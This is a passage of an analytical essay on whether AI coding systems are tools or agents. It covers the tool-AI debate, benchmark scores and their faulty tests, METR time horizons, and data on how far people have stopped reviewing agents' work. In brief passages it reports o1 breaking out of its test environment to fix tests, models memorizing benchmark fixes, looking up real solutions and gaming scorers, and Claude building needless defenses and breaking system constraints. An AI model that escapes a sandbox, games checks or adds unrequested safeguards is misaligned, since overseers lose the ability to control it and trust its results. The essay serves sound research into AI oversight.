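Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, was reviewing a charity that worried about machines far more intelligent than people. He helped run GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and one of his complaints was that this one took it for granted that such machines would be agents. Google Maps plans routes better than he can, he wrote, yet it only scores the possible routes and displays the best, and he is free to ignore it. He described the difference roughly like this:

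```
tool:   1. work out which action A would maximize P, given the data D
        2. describe A, its likely effects and the alternatives
agent:  1. work out which action A would maximize P, given the data D
        2. carry out A
```

If programmers can separate the two steps, they can always write the version that describes. Karnofsky thought nearly all existing software allowed this and that "tool AI" should also be the default picture of advanced AI. Such a tool would have no reason to trick anyone, because nothing in its instructions tells it to bring about A. He answered the objection that a tool would have to act to gather data by saying it could have a fixed set of safe actions and otherwise recommend what data to collect. He also addressed the objection that someone would build an agent anyway to get ahead of rivals, answering that such a person would be ignoring ordinary caution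 and would be unlikely to apply the charity's theories of safe design either.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, reclassifying tool AI as a kind of "planning Oracle", a system that answers questions about what to do. Another short post, *Tools want to become agents*, suggests that a very good planner may recommend being allowed to act, because the planner itself may be its controller's most effective resource. If the clinic's manager asked a planning tool for the cheapest way to keep the booking system running, the correct answer might be to let the tool fix faults as they appear, though she could still reject that advice.

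K. Eric Drexler gave a different argument for the tool side in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected advanced AI to arrive as a large collection of services with bounded tasks, such as translating, designing circuits or developing further services, rather than as one general agent. Together, these services could do everything a general agent could. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes Drexler's later clarification that he did not mean to dismiss concerns about agents and assumed those concerns were important.

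The best-known argument against tool AI, made by the pseudonymous writer Gwern in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, is partly economic. Under Amdahl's law, speeding up one step of a process can't save more time than that step took. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, no improvement to the program can make the whole process more than twice as fast.

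The same arithmetic applies to approving commands. Removing approval speeds up a job more when the model is faster. Suppose a job has 40 commands, and the model and the computer take 15 seconds on each, while a person takes 45 seconds to read and approve it. The job takes 40 minutes with approval and 10 without, so removing the person makes it four times as fast. If a faster model cuts the 15 seconds to 5, the job takes 33 minutes and 20 seconds with approval and 3 minutes and 20 seconds without, so removing the person makes it ten times as fast.

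Gwern also argues that agents learn better than tools. Someone who chooses which ten experiments to run learns more than someone who receives ten results at random, and Gwern finds the same advantage at every level of machine learning, from choosing which part of an input to study to choosing which data to train on. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in records of human games, which is a tool's task, and that made it about as good as a professional. It surpassed people only after playing against itself, because it then reached positions that the records didn't contain. Gwern adds a proof that an agent need never be worse than a tool, because it can always decline to act and only give advice. The proof assumes that the agent has had enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

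### What happened to coding products

Copilot in 2021 was almost exactly what Karnofsky had described. It worked out a likely continuation, displayed it and left the rest to the programmer. Coding agents work differently because, as the failed date import showed, they have to do some of the task before they can finish working out how to do it.

But the two steps are separate again if one looks at the whole task rather than the single command. When an agent works in a sandbox and then opens a pull request, everything in the sandbox is part of the working out, and the pull request is the description that a person accepts or rejects. OpenAI's Codex agent worked roughly this way in 2025. This arrangement keeps much of the idea of tool AI. Karnofsky even thought programmers could gradually relax it, skipping particular human reviews once experience had shown that the steps being reviewed worked.

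Gwern's economic prediction also looks right. Within three months in 2025, Anthropic went from promising to keep the programmer in the loop to advertising a seven-hour run without one. However, the models improved greatly over the same period, so people also had better reasons to trust them. Economic pressure and greater trust would both lead to less supervision. To tell them apart, one could check whether people relax the permissions on a model that has not become more reliable, for example when they have more work to get through.

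Gwern's claim needs qualifying when it comes to performance. In 2024, open-source agents did worse than Agentless, which follows fixed steps. An agent can provably match any tool, but those agents hadn't yet learned when to stop exploring. Agents moved ahead later, probably in part because developers had trained models on the results of the models' own attempts, as Gwern's argument about learning would suggest.

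Drexler can point to harnesses that divide a job among subagents with narrow assignments, some of which only check the others' work. But the same general model usually fills every role, and a coding agent with a shell turned out to be able to attempt many kinds of office work that nobody had built a service for.

Designers are limited by more than economic pressure. They can control an agent's directness of impact with a permission mode, but they have no comparable setting for goal-directedness. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, which accompanies a book on the dangers of advanced AI, objects that engineers can't make an AI docile just by wanting it to be, and that training for effectiveness tends to make systems more driven. Its example is OpenAI's model o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix tests that weren't working. Chan and colleagues made a milder version of this point in 2023 under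 the name "emergent agency". Language models learn to predict text, but adding "let's think step-by-step" to a request made them much better at reasoning in sequence. This ability helps with long tasks, and nobody had built it in separately.

So designers have much less control over what an agent will try than over what it is allowed to do. For example, a company can forbid its agent to leave the sandbox without knowing how to produce a model that never looks for a way out.

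### Arguments for holding back

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argued in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that the risks to people increase as users give up more control. They rank systems by what the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successive levels above that, the model chooses which branch of the program to run, which functions to call, and whether to continue with another step. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code beyond any constraints set in advance.

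Every coding agent writes and runs new code. Read literally, the top level would include the translator's harmless expense tracker, so the words about constraints have to be what distinguishes that level. An agent in a sandbox that can reach only one folder is still constrained, even though it can write anything there. Without the sandbox, much the same program would be what Mitchell and colleagues want nobody to build. Their argument is therefore stronger against removing limits than against a type of software.

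Kasirzadeh and Gabriel largely agree. They call full autonomy undesirable unless the system's effects are wholly contained, its capabilities are limited, and its aims are robustly in line with people's. Feng and colleagues are more willing to consider it in a closed environment, or where someone can show that user involvement makes the result worse.

That can happen, as it did in Gwern's history of "advanced chess", in which a person and a program play as a team. At first the person chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the program proposed moves and the person picked among them. From around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse. But chess has fixed rules and an undisputed winner, so a person can add nothing to a strong enough program. The translator knows how her bank writes dates and what she wants to find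 out about her spending, and even a better programmer would have to ask her or guess. An approver who contributes only programming skill will become dispensable much sooner than one who knows what the software is for.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues went further in the same year, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by proposing a "Scientist AI" that has no goals in the world. One part would form theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. It would be designed to understand things rather than to imitate or please people. Besides helping with research, it could act as a guardrail for ordinary agents by estimating how likely a proposed action is to do harm and blocking the action if the risk is too high. In a coding harness, it might estimate the chance that a command will destroy the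 only copy of a file, which would give users of the overnight setting some of the protection that approval gives, without the wait. In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit, to develop the idea.

Gwern's argument about learning applies here too. A system that isn't allowed to run the import has to predict the error message instead of reading it. This matters less for a guardrail, which has to recognize a dangerous command rather than find one that works. The guardrail may still make mistakes, and a harness that acts on its decisions lets one program authorize another. Someone has to decide how much risk to allow, and that decision will face the same pressure as the choice of permission mode, because a stricter limit interrupts more work.

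### Whether the scale hides a threshold

A critic can accept that agency comes in degrees and still argue that all these levels obscure the most important change, which comes when nobody reads the output before it takes effect. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give examples that illustrate this. A program that recommends trades differs greatly from one that makes them, and so does a medical system that suggests a diagnosis to a doctor from one that administers the treatment.

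This is a good objection to any scheme that adds everything up into one score. It is weaker against schemes that keep the dimensions apart, because they list directness of impact separately. The point at which people stop reading doesn't separate tools from agents, since a payroll program pays thousands of people without anyone checking each transfer, and hardly anybody calls it an agent. The change also doesn't depend on the software alone, as the translator made it with a setting and could have reversed it the next day.

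One project may also have several such lines. The agent's code for the clinic has a small effect when it runs in the sandbox, a larger one when someone merges it, and a serious one when patients start to book with it. A person who reads none of the code at the first point and all of it at the second has given up little control. Feng and colleagues note, in a different context, that an agent that can do something risky after one simple approval may be about as dangerous as one that needs no approval.

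Arithmetic suggests that the number of faults that get through doesn't jump when people stop reading changes. Let r be the share of changes that somebody reads, and c the share of faults in those changes that the reader catches. If the reader picks changes at random, the share of faults that gets through is 1 − rc. With c at 0.6, that is 40% when the reader reads every change, 94% when they read a tenth and 100% when they read none. Nearly all the protection is lost before reading stops, and a rule that only requires "a human in the loop" could be satisfied by someone who reads a tenth of the changes.

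Someone who reads none of an agent's changes can't know how the work is going until the clinic's patients complain. Reading even a small sample helps. If a reviewer reads 20 of 400 changes at random and finds two faulty, they can estimate that about 40 are faulty altogether, and may decide to read more.

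## How much software these systems can finish without help

Someone who reads 20 of an agent's 400 changes can trust the rest only if the agent usually gets things right without help. How often it does so also affects whether it counts as a tool. If the translator had to step in to help her agent every few minutes, she would be using it much as she uses a spreadsheet, and nobody would argue about who chose the means. But most people would say she had delegated the job if the agent could reliably finish work that takes a programmer a week.

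### What a passed test is worth

For years researchers mostly measured this with SWE-bench, the collection Yang and colleagues used to test SWE-agent. The agent gets a real issue (a fault report or feature request) and the repository as it was before a human developer addressed it. The scorer then judges the agent's change with tests the agent hasn't seen. Some of these tests failed before the human developer's fix and passed after it, while others passed all along and must still pass. If the clinic's booking system were in the collection, a user might have reported that two patients can book the same slot, and the hidden tests would try this at several times of day and check that cancelling still works.

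When SWE-bench appeared in 2023, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. Developers later moved to SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of 500 tasks, where the top score had reached 75.2% by July 2025. That December, *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025) listed the companies' own figures of 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, 80.0% for GPT-5.2 and 76.2% for Gemini 3 Pro. By June 2026 the best score was 93.9%, according to the vendor blog CodingFleet.

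In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's tasks that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. For example, a hidden test can require an error message to use wording that the issue never mentions. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems.

These findings make the highest scores look odd. In 82 tasks (59.4% of 138), the tests reject correct answers. A model that scores 93.9% on 500 tasks fails about 30, so even if all its failures were among those 82, it passed about 50 of them. It may have guessed what the tests required or memorized the original fix.

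Scale, a company that builds AI benchmarks, had already tried to make it harder for models to solve tasks from memory. Scale's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, drawn from private commercial code and from public projects whose licenses discourage AI developers from training on them. The average solution changes 107 lines across four files. At launch in September 2025, GPT-5 had the highest score, 23.3%, but it scored only 14.9% on the private code. Nine months later the best score was 80.3%, again according to CodingFleet, but a 2026 audit found faulty tests in this benchmark too.

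Maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, may also reject a patch that passes every test. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied whether maintainers would merge patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests. According to a short summary, *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), the maintainers rejected half, mostly for poor code quality or for breaking the project's conventions. If the same proportion held for a system that solves 80% of the tasks, maintainers would accept its work on about 40%.

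Maintainers also turn down human patches, and a person whose patch comes back with comments normally fixes it and tries again, so I would not count the other half as wasted.

An agent can do that too if somebody writes the comments, but writing them is a kind of help that benchmark scores don't account for.

### Harder benchmarks

Newer benchmarks have longer tasks. Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's top model of June 2026, kept working usefully for close to 20 hours on many of the tasks in FrontierSWE. In Terminal-Bench, agents carry out tasks from the command line. Cognition, the company behind Devin, runs another benchmark called FrontierCode.

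All three big American developers released new models in November 2026, and most of the benchmark scores come from the developers themselves. TecAdmin's (2026) round-up of the month's releases advises readers to treat such numbers as claims. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* compares the companies on FrontierSWE, and Mint's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launched* gives Anthropic's FrontierCode results. Zvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* collects the Terminal-Bench figures from Anthropic's model card, and Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* gives OpenAI's September figure for the same benchmark.

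| Benchmark | Scores | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE v2 | Claude Fable 5.2 69.9%, GPT-6 Astra 65.5%, Claude Opus 5.5 62.3%, Gemini 4 Carbon 61.2% | Anthropic's table for the Claude models (TecAdmin); Hindustan Times for the others |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Fable 5.2 67.6%, Opus 5.5 66.4%, GPT-6.1 Sol 58.2%, GPT-6 Astra 57.7% | Anthropic for the Claude models, the public leaderboard for Sol, OpenAI for Astra |
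| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | Gemini 4 Hydrogen 57%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 18.2% | Google (TecAdmin) |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Fable 5.2 49.1%, Opus 5.5 45.5% | Anthropic (Mint) |

Small gaps between companies' benchmark scores mean little, because each company can pick a harness that suits its model. Changing the harness alone once moved o4-mini's score by 48 points. The newest model doesn't always score highest. On ProgramBench, Fable 5.2 scored 85.6%, below the cheaper Opus 5.5 at 91.2%. Of OpenAI's two November models, Sol scores at most 0.5 points below Astra on FrontierCode 2.0 and costs roughly 80% less to run, according to the company's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

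An agent that scores 70% fails three jobs in ten, and someone who leaves it working overnight doesn't know which ones. She could find out from good tests, so it matters whether agents can write them.

Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* includes 90 tasks, drawn from 11 production repositories, that measure how well agents write tests. In each task, the agent gets a loose description of the behavior to test and a repository that is missing some important tests. A language model first checks that the agent has listed its new tests accurately. The tests must then pass on the working code and all fail once the code they are supposed to test is removed. Finally, a language model compares the tests with human experts' list of the cases they must cover.

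That last step is needed because removing the code exposes only tests that check nothing. The clinic's bad test tries to double-book only nine o'clock on a Monday. It would pass on working code and fail once the check for double bookings was gone, so only the experts' list would show that it misses every other slot. Scale Labs reports that the top models score below 45%, but the figure is undated and may be well behind what the November models can do. In July 2026, Scale Labs had to change the tasks because leading models had started looking up the projects' real fixes.

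### Measuring tasks by the hours people need

Percentages from different benchmarks are hard to compare, and METR's time horizon is meant to put systems on one scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines it as the time people typically take to complete tasks on which a model has a 50% success rate. METR's researchers first timed people with relevant expertise on the tasks. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus describes one of the longer tasks, writing code that processes payments and catches duplicates from different time zones and in different currencies. The specification is 3,000 words long, and experts took an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes.

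METR then ran each model about eight times on each task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length. One way to write it is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and p is one half.

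Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, makes a convenient example. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives its 50% horizon as 4 hours and 49 minutes, or 289 minutes, and its 80% horizon as only 27 minutes. A chance of 80% means that (27/289)^b is 0.25, which makes b about 0.585. For a two-hour task, (120/289)^0.585 comes to about 0.60, and 1/1.60 is about 63%. The same curve gives these chances:

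| Time a skilled person needs | Implied chance of success |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 95% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 63% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

(The values at the ends of the table depend heavily on the shape of the curve.) If the translator's expense tracker would take a programmer two hours, the translator would have had about a three-in-eight chance of waking up to a broken one. Someone with twenty such jobs would expect to step in on seven or eight of them. So a user could feel that she was delegating short jobs but helping the same model through long ones, all on the same day.

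The time horizon measures tasks by how long they would take a human, though people often misread it as how long an agent can keep running. An agent may do five hours of human work in twenty minutes, or spend all night on something a programmer would finish in a morning. We therefore can't infer the model's time horizon from the seven-hour run at Rakuten.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives time horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The 2025 paper estimated that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs of faster growth from 2024. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks in January, and most of the new figures fell within the old margins of error.

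But METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. To estimate a model's horizon, it needs some tasks that the model can do and plenty that it can't, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, and Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real.

METR released a new version on 20 November 2026, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, compared with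 a little over threefold when it doubled every seven months.

Models did less well on open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Most software projects require similar judgments about what is worth building and whether the result is good, though neither task is ordinary programming.

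### The same measure in real work

Critics had been complaining about the tasks for some time. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks the results say almost nothing about the replacement of human workers, and he can quote METR's own researchers on how their tasks differ from real ones. A program can score all of them, which rules out much that calls for judgment. None involves working with or against other agents. Few penalize a single bad mistake or make the agent economize on something scarce. Witkin also objects that METR timed a very small sample of people, drawn from its own circle. (Models that game the scorer can distort the horizons too.)

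The rise from minutes to hours holds up despite these objections, since the tasks were just as artificial when models failed them. But the objections make it risky to assume that the same number of hours applies to office work.

OpenAI has published figures on its own researchers' work, which TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* summarizes.

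| Work a person would need | Finished without human intervention, March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeed about half the time on tasks that are about two to four hours long at OpenAI, and about a week long among METR's tasks. Success also varies with the kind of work, with agents managing 79% when they monitored training runs but only 25% when they wrote software for serving models to users. Jobs that look complete can contain mistakes that take a person a lot of work to correct.

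In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares estimates of the longest tasks AI agents can complete with 80% success, measured by how long the tasks take people. He gets about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's own figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests, and about nine minutes at Google. An estimate based on METR's trend is 33 times the OpenAI figure. Naam attributes part of the gap to differences in programmers' speed. METR timed generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who knows the code may be as much as ten times faster, so a task that counts as ten hours for METR could count as one at OpenAI. If the full factor of ten applied, the METR-based estimate would still be about three times the OpenAI figure.

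Some of that remainder may come from which tasks researchers choose to hand over. People who learn that an agent can do easy jobs start giving it harder ones, so the success rate understates the improvement. Naam is still right that figures from real work are better evidence than extrapolation of how often people have to help. The figures come from companies that sell the systems, but a company has little to gain from reporting that its agents fail more than half the time.

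### Copies and new designs

The large projects of 2026 are single successes, and people with an interest in success chose which ones to publish, so they may not be much stronger evidence of independence than these averages, even though they look it. Some of the projects also had something existing to compare the new software with and others did not, a difference that line counts don't show.

Carlini's agents wrote a C compiler of about 100,000 lines. They had an almost ideal reference in GCC, an established compiler, because they could check the result for any program against it without anyone writing down the right answers. When the agents all got stuck on the same fault while building Linux, Carlini had GCC compile most of the files and the new compiler only a random remainder. The agents could then trace each failure to a few files and work on different faults. The finished compiler still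 produced slower code than GCC does with its optimizations turned off.

The agents that ported Bun to Rust in July could check their work against the old version. Where the two behaved differently, the new one was presumably wrong, so the agents never had to decide what Bun should do. Anthropic reports a similar job in November, when Fable 5.2 helped move a critical service from Python to Rust and the service then started about 26 times faster, according to Mint.

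Cursor's agents had published web standards to follow and other browsers to imitate, but the browser they built was buggy and incomplete. A reference is evidently not enough when the job is very large and the agents don't check their work against it thoroughly.

Scion, which Anthropic described in October 2026, is closer to a new design. It is a source control system, which stores a repository and its history, and it replaced Git, the system most programmers use. Git had begun to have trouble handling the load. Changes merged at Anthropic rose from about 2,500 a day in May to over 30,000 in September, as @IT reports, and the company's automated checks alone fetched copies of the code about 25 million times a day. Git gives every user a complete copy that works offline, while Scion's designers assumed that every user, human or agent, is always connected, so each machine can fetch only the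 files it reads.

Seven people at Anthropic took five months to build Scion, a replacement for the company's Git servers, along with a code-review program and half a dozen related systems, and to move the company over to them. Second Thoughts, a newsletter that quotes Anthropic's account at length, points out that a similar project at Google took a larger team more than four years, although Google's problem was harder. Anthropic says that Scion uses a two-hundredth of the computing resources the Git servers needed, and that fetching code now takes seconds instead of minutes.

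All the engineers on the project now rate Claude as better than themselves at writing code, and they credit it with "immense amounts of code", including tests they would never have had time for. They kept responsibility for the overall system design and the decisions about tradeoffs. They found that their job was very often to tell Claude "no", because it would break one of the system's core constraints to satisfy a pattern that should never have been there, or build elaborate defenses against hypothetical problems. They still review every change, but they now check its intent instead of reading it line by line.

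Even Scion built on existing work. Its designers studied the systems that Google and Meta had built for the same purpose, and according to Second Thoughts they used established commercial services to store data. They could also compare Scion's output files with those in Git. But they couldn't use an existing program to check whether giving up offline work was a good idea, and they kept that kind of decision for themselves.

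Anthropic's November experiment tests the pattern because it left more of the design to the model. One engineer gave Fable 5.2 an empty folder and asked for a prototype operating system. More than 1,000 subagents worked around the clock for eight days, and the result boots on a laptop, stores files and has windows, a login screen and an installer, according to Hindustan Times. That is a lot of software from one request, but there are decades of published examples of operating systems, and the prototype didn't have to meet the needs of any users.

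If the translator wanted her finished expense tracker turned into a phone application, an agent could work on it for a week without her, entering the same payments in both versions and correcting the new one until the totals agreed. The original tracker was a much smaller job, but it required her help because only she could say how it should treat refunds.

### Counting the rescues

This evidence gives considerable support to people who consider coding systems agents rather than tools. They can argue that a system that fixes Bun's 1,600 compiler errors overnight, or finishes work that takes a person a week, makes too many choices for them to be attributed to its user. They can add that a human contractor would also have had to ask about the refunds, and that needing to ask would not make the contractor a tool.

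Defenders of the tool view can answer that people supplied what made the long runs possible. Carlini thought of using GCC to isolate the faults, and Anthropic's engineers knew which constraints Scion needed. That is a fair description of 2026, but basing the view on it is risky. If agents build the next operating system from a one-sentence prompt and people like using it, defenders who relied on the engineers' contribution will have to concede or argue from purposes and stakes instead.

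The results fit most easily with the idea that agency comes in degrees along separate dimensions. An agent may work for a week without help when porting existing software but need help within an hour on a new design, so how long a model can work alone depends on the task. A designer can also change how long it works alone, without changing the model, by giving it a reference or better tests.

Researchers could get better evidence by giving the same agent two sets of jobs that take skilled people equally long. In one set, the agent would have a working program to copy, and in the other, only a description of what somebody needs. Observers would log every time a person answered a question, rejected a plan or repaired the result, and maintainers who didn't know whether a person or an agent had written the code would decide whether to accept it. If the agent needed help equally rarely on both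 sets, the "no" from engineers at Anthropic would begin to look like a temporary weakness of 2026 models. If it needed far more help on the new designs, and still did as models improved, that would be the best evidence yet that agents are still tools.

Somebody other than the developer should choose the jobs beforehand, so that the failures get published too. The log should stay open for a month or two after the agent reports finishing, because the clinic would learn about its double bookings only when two patients turned up at the same time.

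## How far people have stopped supervising them

An agent that could finish a week's work alone may still have to wait for a person to approve every command. METR's tests measure what a model can do when nobody interferes, but the translator decides each evening whether to let her agent work unsupervised. If people approve every step, a coding agent chooses how to do its work only in the sense that a junior clerk chooses the wording of letters somebody else must sign. It is harder to compare the agent to a spreadsheet if nobody looks at its work until customers are using it. People who think agency depends on design also need to know which settings users choose, because a permission mode has little effect if everyone switches it off.

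### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which can observe how people use its own coding agent, Claude Code. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. The researchers couldn't inspect the conversations for privacy reasons, so they had Claude classify them. They also timed each turn in Claude Code, from when Claude begins work on a message until it finishes or asks a question, or the user interrupts it.

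The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed, but the longest turns grew. The 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests that it fell because the number of users doubled in a few weeks and because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work.

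A 45-second turn doesn't prove close supervision, because the user may have asked a quick question or the model may simply be faster. The longest turns are more informative. They lengthened steadily instead of jumping with each new model, so better models can't be the whole reason people leave agents alone for longer. Anthropic infers that users could already have given existing models more independence than they did. But the steady rise doesn't show whether the cause was work pressure, users' growing experience or Anthropic's daily improvements to the harness. Anthropic's own staff had some grounds for stepping in less. Between August and December 2025, their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

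By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned this off completely in about 20% of their sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times.

Suppose the translator watches her agent work one evening in the cautious mode. It proposes an import that reads dates as month/day/year, and she refuses. This doesn't count as an interruption, because the agent had already stopped to ask. The next evening she turns approval off but keeps watching. The agent writes the same line, and she stops it and types "the day comes first". A record of the two sessions would show that she went from requiring approval for everything to requiring none, and from no interruptions to one, although she caught the same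 mistake both times.

She may even supervise better by watching than by approving each command. If she had to approve forty commands in a row, she would probably stop reading them long before the last one. Watching lets her save her attention for the import.

But this explanation only works if the user keeps watching. An interruption shows that somebody was watching, but when there isn't one, the user may have read every line or been away from the screen. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. And people who reach 750 sessions may have been more willing to delegate from the start than those who gave up after twenty. Interruptions also aren't always corrections. In 32% of cases the user supplied missing technical context or corrected something, but in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

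Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Most often, it offered a choice between approaches. Asking helps only when the model detects that something is uncertain. The translator's agent never asked about the dates, because nothing in its first attempt flagged them as uncertain.

Anthropic also sampled 998,481 tool calls made by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 73% of the calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler, where more can go wrong, perhaps because nobody wants to approve thousands of steps. Claude sometimes wrongly identified human involvement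 in the records, so the true figures may be lower. But someone may have reviewed the finished work later, where Anthropic couldn't observe it.

### Who makes which decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) looks at who makes the decisions, because a person can approve every command without deciding anything, or decide everything important in one message and then leave. It covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the important decisions in each session, classified each as planning or execution, and attributed it to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions settle the goal, the general approach and when the job is finished, while execution decisions settle details such as how to write a function or which command to use.

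On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions. A typical session had about four turns, and Claude took around ten actions in response to each user message.

This is close to what Miehling and colleagues called autonomy in means and not in ends, and both sides can quote it. But the percentages count every decision equally, however much it matters. In the expense-tracker run, the order of day and month would be one execution decision among dozens, though getting it wrong could have put half the payments under the wrong month. How to treat refunds is a planning decision, but the model made it because the translator never thought of it. A user could make 70% of the planning decisions and still miss the one that mattered most to her.

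People who knew more about the task delegated more at a time. A message from an expert led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice. Expertise here means knowledge of the task, not of programming, so an accountant who knows which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert even if she has never written a script. Novices' sessions ended in success backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users at intermediate level and above. Specifying the result precisely is a way of supervising in advance, so the more knowledgeable users may have had less need to intervene later.

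The study leaves out non-interactive use, where a script or schedule can start a run with nobody at the keyboard. Anthropic describes this use as a substantial share of activity. If people have stopped supervising agents anywhere, it is probably in these runs, so both of Anthropic's studies likely overstate how closely people supervise coding agents overall.

Newer figures suggest longer runs. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses records from companies that use Jellyfish's software to track their engineers' work. In spring 2026, the median stretch of Claude Code activity between human inputs was still short, at one minute, but the 99.9th percentile was 94 minutes. In 83% of the stretches longer than that, a person was active for at most 30% of the time. Jellyfish's customers differ from Anthropic's users in general, so the increase from 45 minutes to 94 doesn't establish a trend.

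An agent may also do little work during a long run. Jellyfish Research found one agent that had been running for over three hours because it was waiting for a project's automatic checks to finish, and another that looked at something every ten minutes and produced nothing. But long runs with little human involvement added about 11,800 lines of code on average, after subtracting deletions. A reviewer who reads 500 lines an hour would need about three working days to get through that much code.

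In the latest report on the subject, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied a single employer. They found that by August 2026, agents that employees directed interactively worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. They call human attention the bottleneck. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents wrote.

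Agents at Anthropic spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. This could mean that people still control the work so closely that the agents can't get on with it, or equally that agents finish hours before their users check on them. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that Wilmers and colleagues don't discuss whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent, like an unused photocopier, costs little.

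Supervising agents still takes up a lot of people's time at Anthropic. The share of interactive sessions devoted to setting up, directing and monitoring agents rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Hochstein comes from a tradition in safety research that would expect this, since it holds that automation changes people's work rather than reducing it. Hale (2026) reports in *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older* that employees are also spending more time in meetings.

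### Who wrote the code and who read it

AI companies more often publish the share of their code that AI wrote. At Anthropic, it was in the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing over 80% of the code that went into the company's products, and over 90% by management's estimate when scripts and experiments were included. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* says that Anthropic has since given a figure in an amended filing for its stock-market launch, a document with legal weight. According to the filing, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026.

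Thubron's *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written* collects other companies' claims about how much of their code AI writes, including 75% at Google and 20% to 30% in some of Microsoft's repositories. Thubron warns that some companies count new code, some count shipped code, and some count anything written with AI assistance.

Even a perfectly comparable figure for the share of code written by AI wouldn't measure supervision. Anthropic's engineers credit Claude with an enormous part of Scion, yet they reviewed every change. If a programmer writes every line himself and merges it without showing anyone, the AI share is zero, but nobody has supervised the work.

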